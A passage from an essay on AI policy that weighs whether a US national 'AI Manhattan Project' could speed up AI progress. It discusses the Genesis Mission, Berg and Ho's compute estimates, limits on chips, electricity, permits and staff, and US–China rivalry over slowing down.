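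China's record is also only partly relevant to the concentration reply, because nearly all of this effort goes into reproducing what foreign companies already make. A country can follow half a year behind only while others keep advancing. If scarcity hit every country at once, nobody would be selling old ASML parts or publishing results to copy.

### Proposals for an American project

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at every kind of mental work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted in "The Project", part of his *Situational Awareness* series, that by about 2026 or 2027 officials would be asking whether to start such a programme. Private companies still lead the work.

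The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the nearest thing to a national project. He compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but its purpose is different. The Department of Energy is to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories so that AI can speed up research in fields such as fusion, materials and biotechnology. The mission aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade.

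In the mission's first month, the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including the main AI companies, and announced about $320 million of funding. Trump gave the department until August 2026 to demonstrate the system on at least one scientific problem. A single demonstration would be little evidence that the mission can meet its goal of doubling productivity, which will take years to measure. The mission is still a more relevant test of the concentration reply than a larger language model would be, because it aims at progress in many fields.

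Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimate for Epoch AI how much further a government could go. They assume that it would take over private computing power and spend the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project did at its peak, about $122 billion a year today, or as the Apollo moon programme did, about $244 billion. At the higher figure, three years of spending would pay for a training run of

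0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 244 × 10⁹ × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

In this estimate, 80 percent of the money goes on hardware. A dollar's worth of chips initially does 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second, and that figure rises by 30 percent a year. The run lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds). The chips achieve 40 percent of their peak speed, and simpler arithmetic doubles their output. A budget equal to the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would pay for half as much.

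Berg and Ho also projected Nvidia's sales and concluded that an American project could gather the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their overall estimate is 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about two years before private companies would reach that number if the trend at the time continued.

No such project began in 2025, so the estimate's 2027 date is no longer realistic. Private investment has also grown greatly. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, three times the Apollo figure and six times the Manhattan Project's. At that rate, they would invest the equivalent of the Genesis Mission's first $320 million in about four hours. Not all of their investment goes on AI, but Nvidia alone is on course to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s worldwide this year. Money is therefore no longer the main thing a government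 could add.

### What a state could add beyond money

A government could pool chips that rival companies now use separately. Berg and Ho calculate that this alone would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power, equal to about a year of normal growth. The gain would happen only once, and the project would still depend on Taiwan for new processors and mostly on South Korea for memory. American officials can't order factories there to put the project first. A government might start such a project because of a war over Taiwan, but the war would also cut off most of its chip supply.

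Electricity is easier for a government to direct. Berg and Ho estimate that 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 GW, more than New York City uses on average. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can make suppliers fill certain orders first. The Manhattan Project used AAA ratings in the same way. Developers had already planned 8.8 GW of new gas power for 2027, which a project could draw on, but much of it was meant for other data centres. American developers already expected a shortage of about 32 GW, so giving one project its electricity sooner would make the others wait longer.

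Permits could make more difference, because they delay new supply as well as affecting who gets it. The Department of Energy has offered companies land for data centres at four of its sites, including Oak Ridge. Building on federal land avoids some local obstacles, but a new power line still has to cross other people's land. Congress could shorten these procedures in a declared emergency, though the strength of political opposition would depend on how worried voters were about AI.

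Staff may be the hardest resource to concentrate. A government could let researchers from rival companies share what they know, as American rubber companies did in 1942. But sharing weakened the rubber companies' incentive to improve their methods, and rivalry drives much of the progress in AI. Researchers who disliked secrecy or military control could leave, and many are foreign citizens who might not get security clearance. Japan's Fifth Generation project shows the danger of committing everyone to one approach.

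Some delays would remain even with every resource in place. Berg and Ho point out that developers have to run a series of experiments before each large increase in scale, and each one takes time. Their estimate leaves out this delay, so it is probably too optimistic.

### A state that chooses to slow down

A government that controlled most of the country's AI computing could also use less of it, and stopping one national project would be much simpler than stopping several competing companies. The argument that a state could speed up AI by concentrating resources depends on a state under pressure wanting faster progress. In 1942, Germany's government could have concentrated resources on an atomic bomb but chose other weapons.

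Rivalry between the US and China makes slowing down harder. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, so he wants to keep that lead as large as possible. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, replies that nobody in Washington could tell her how large a lead would be enough. She thinks many Americans treat China's ambitions as if it had already achieved them, so calls to get further ahead first can always postpone a slowdown.

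An agreement with China would reduce this pressure, but talks are at an early stage. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a regular dialogue between the two governments, Axios reported. The next exchange is due by November. Exchanging warnings is much easier than limiting AI development, which would require each country to check how many chips the other was using.
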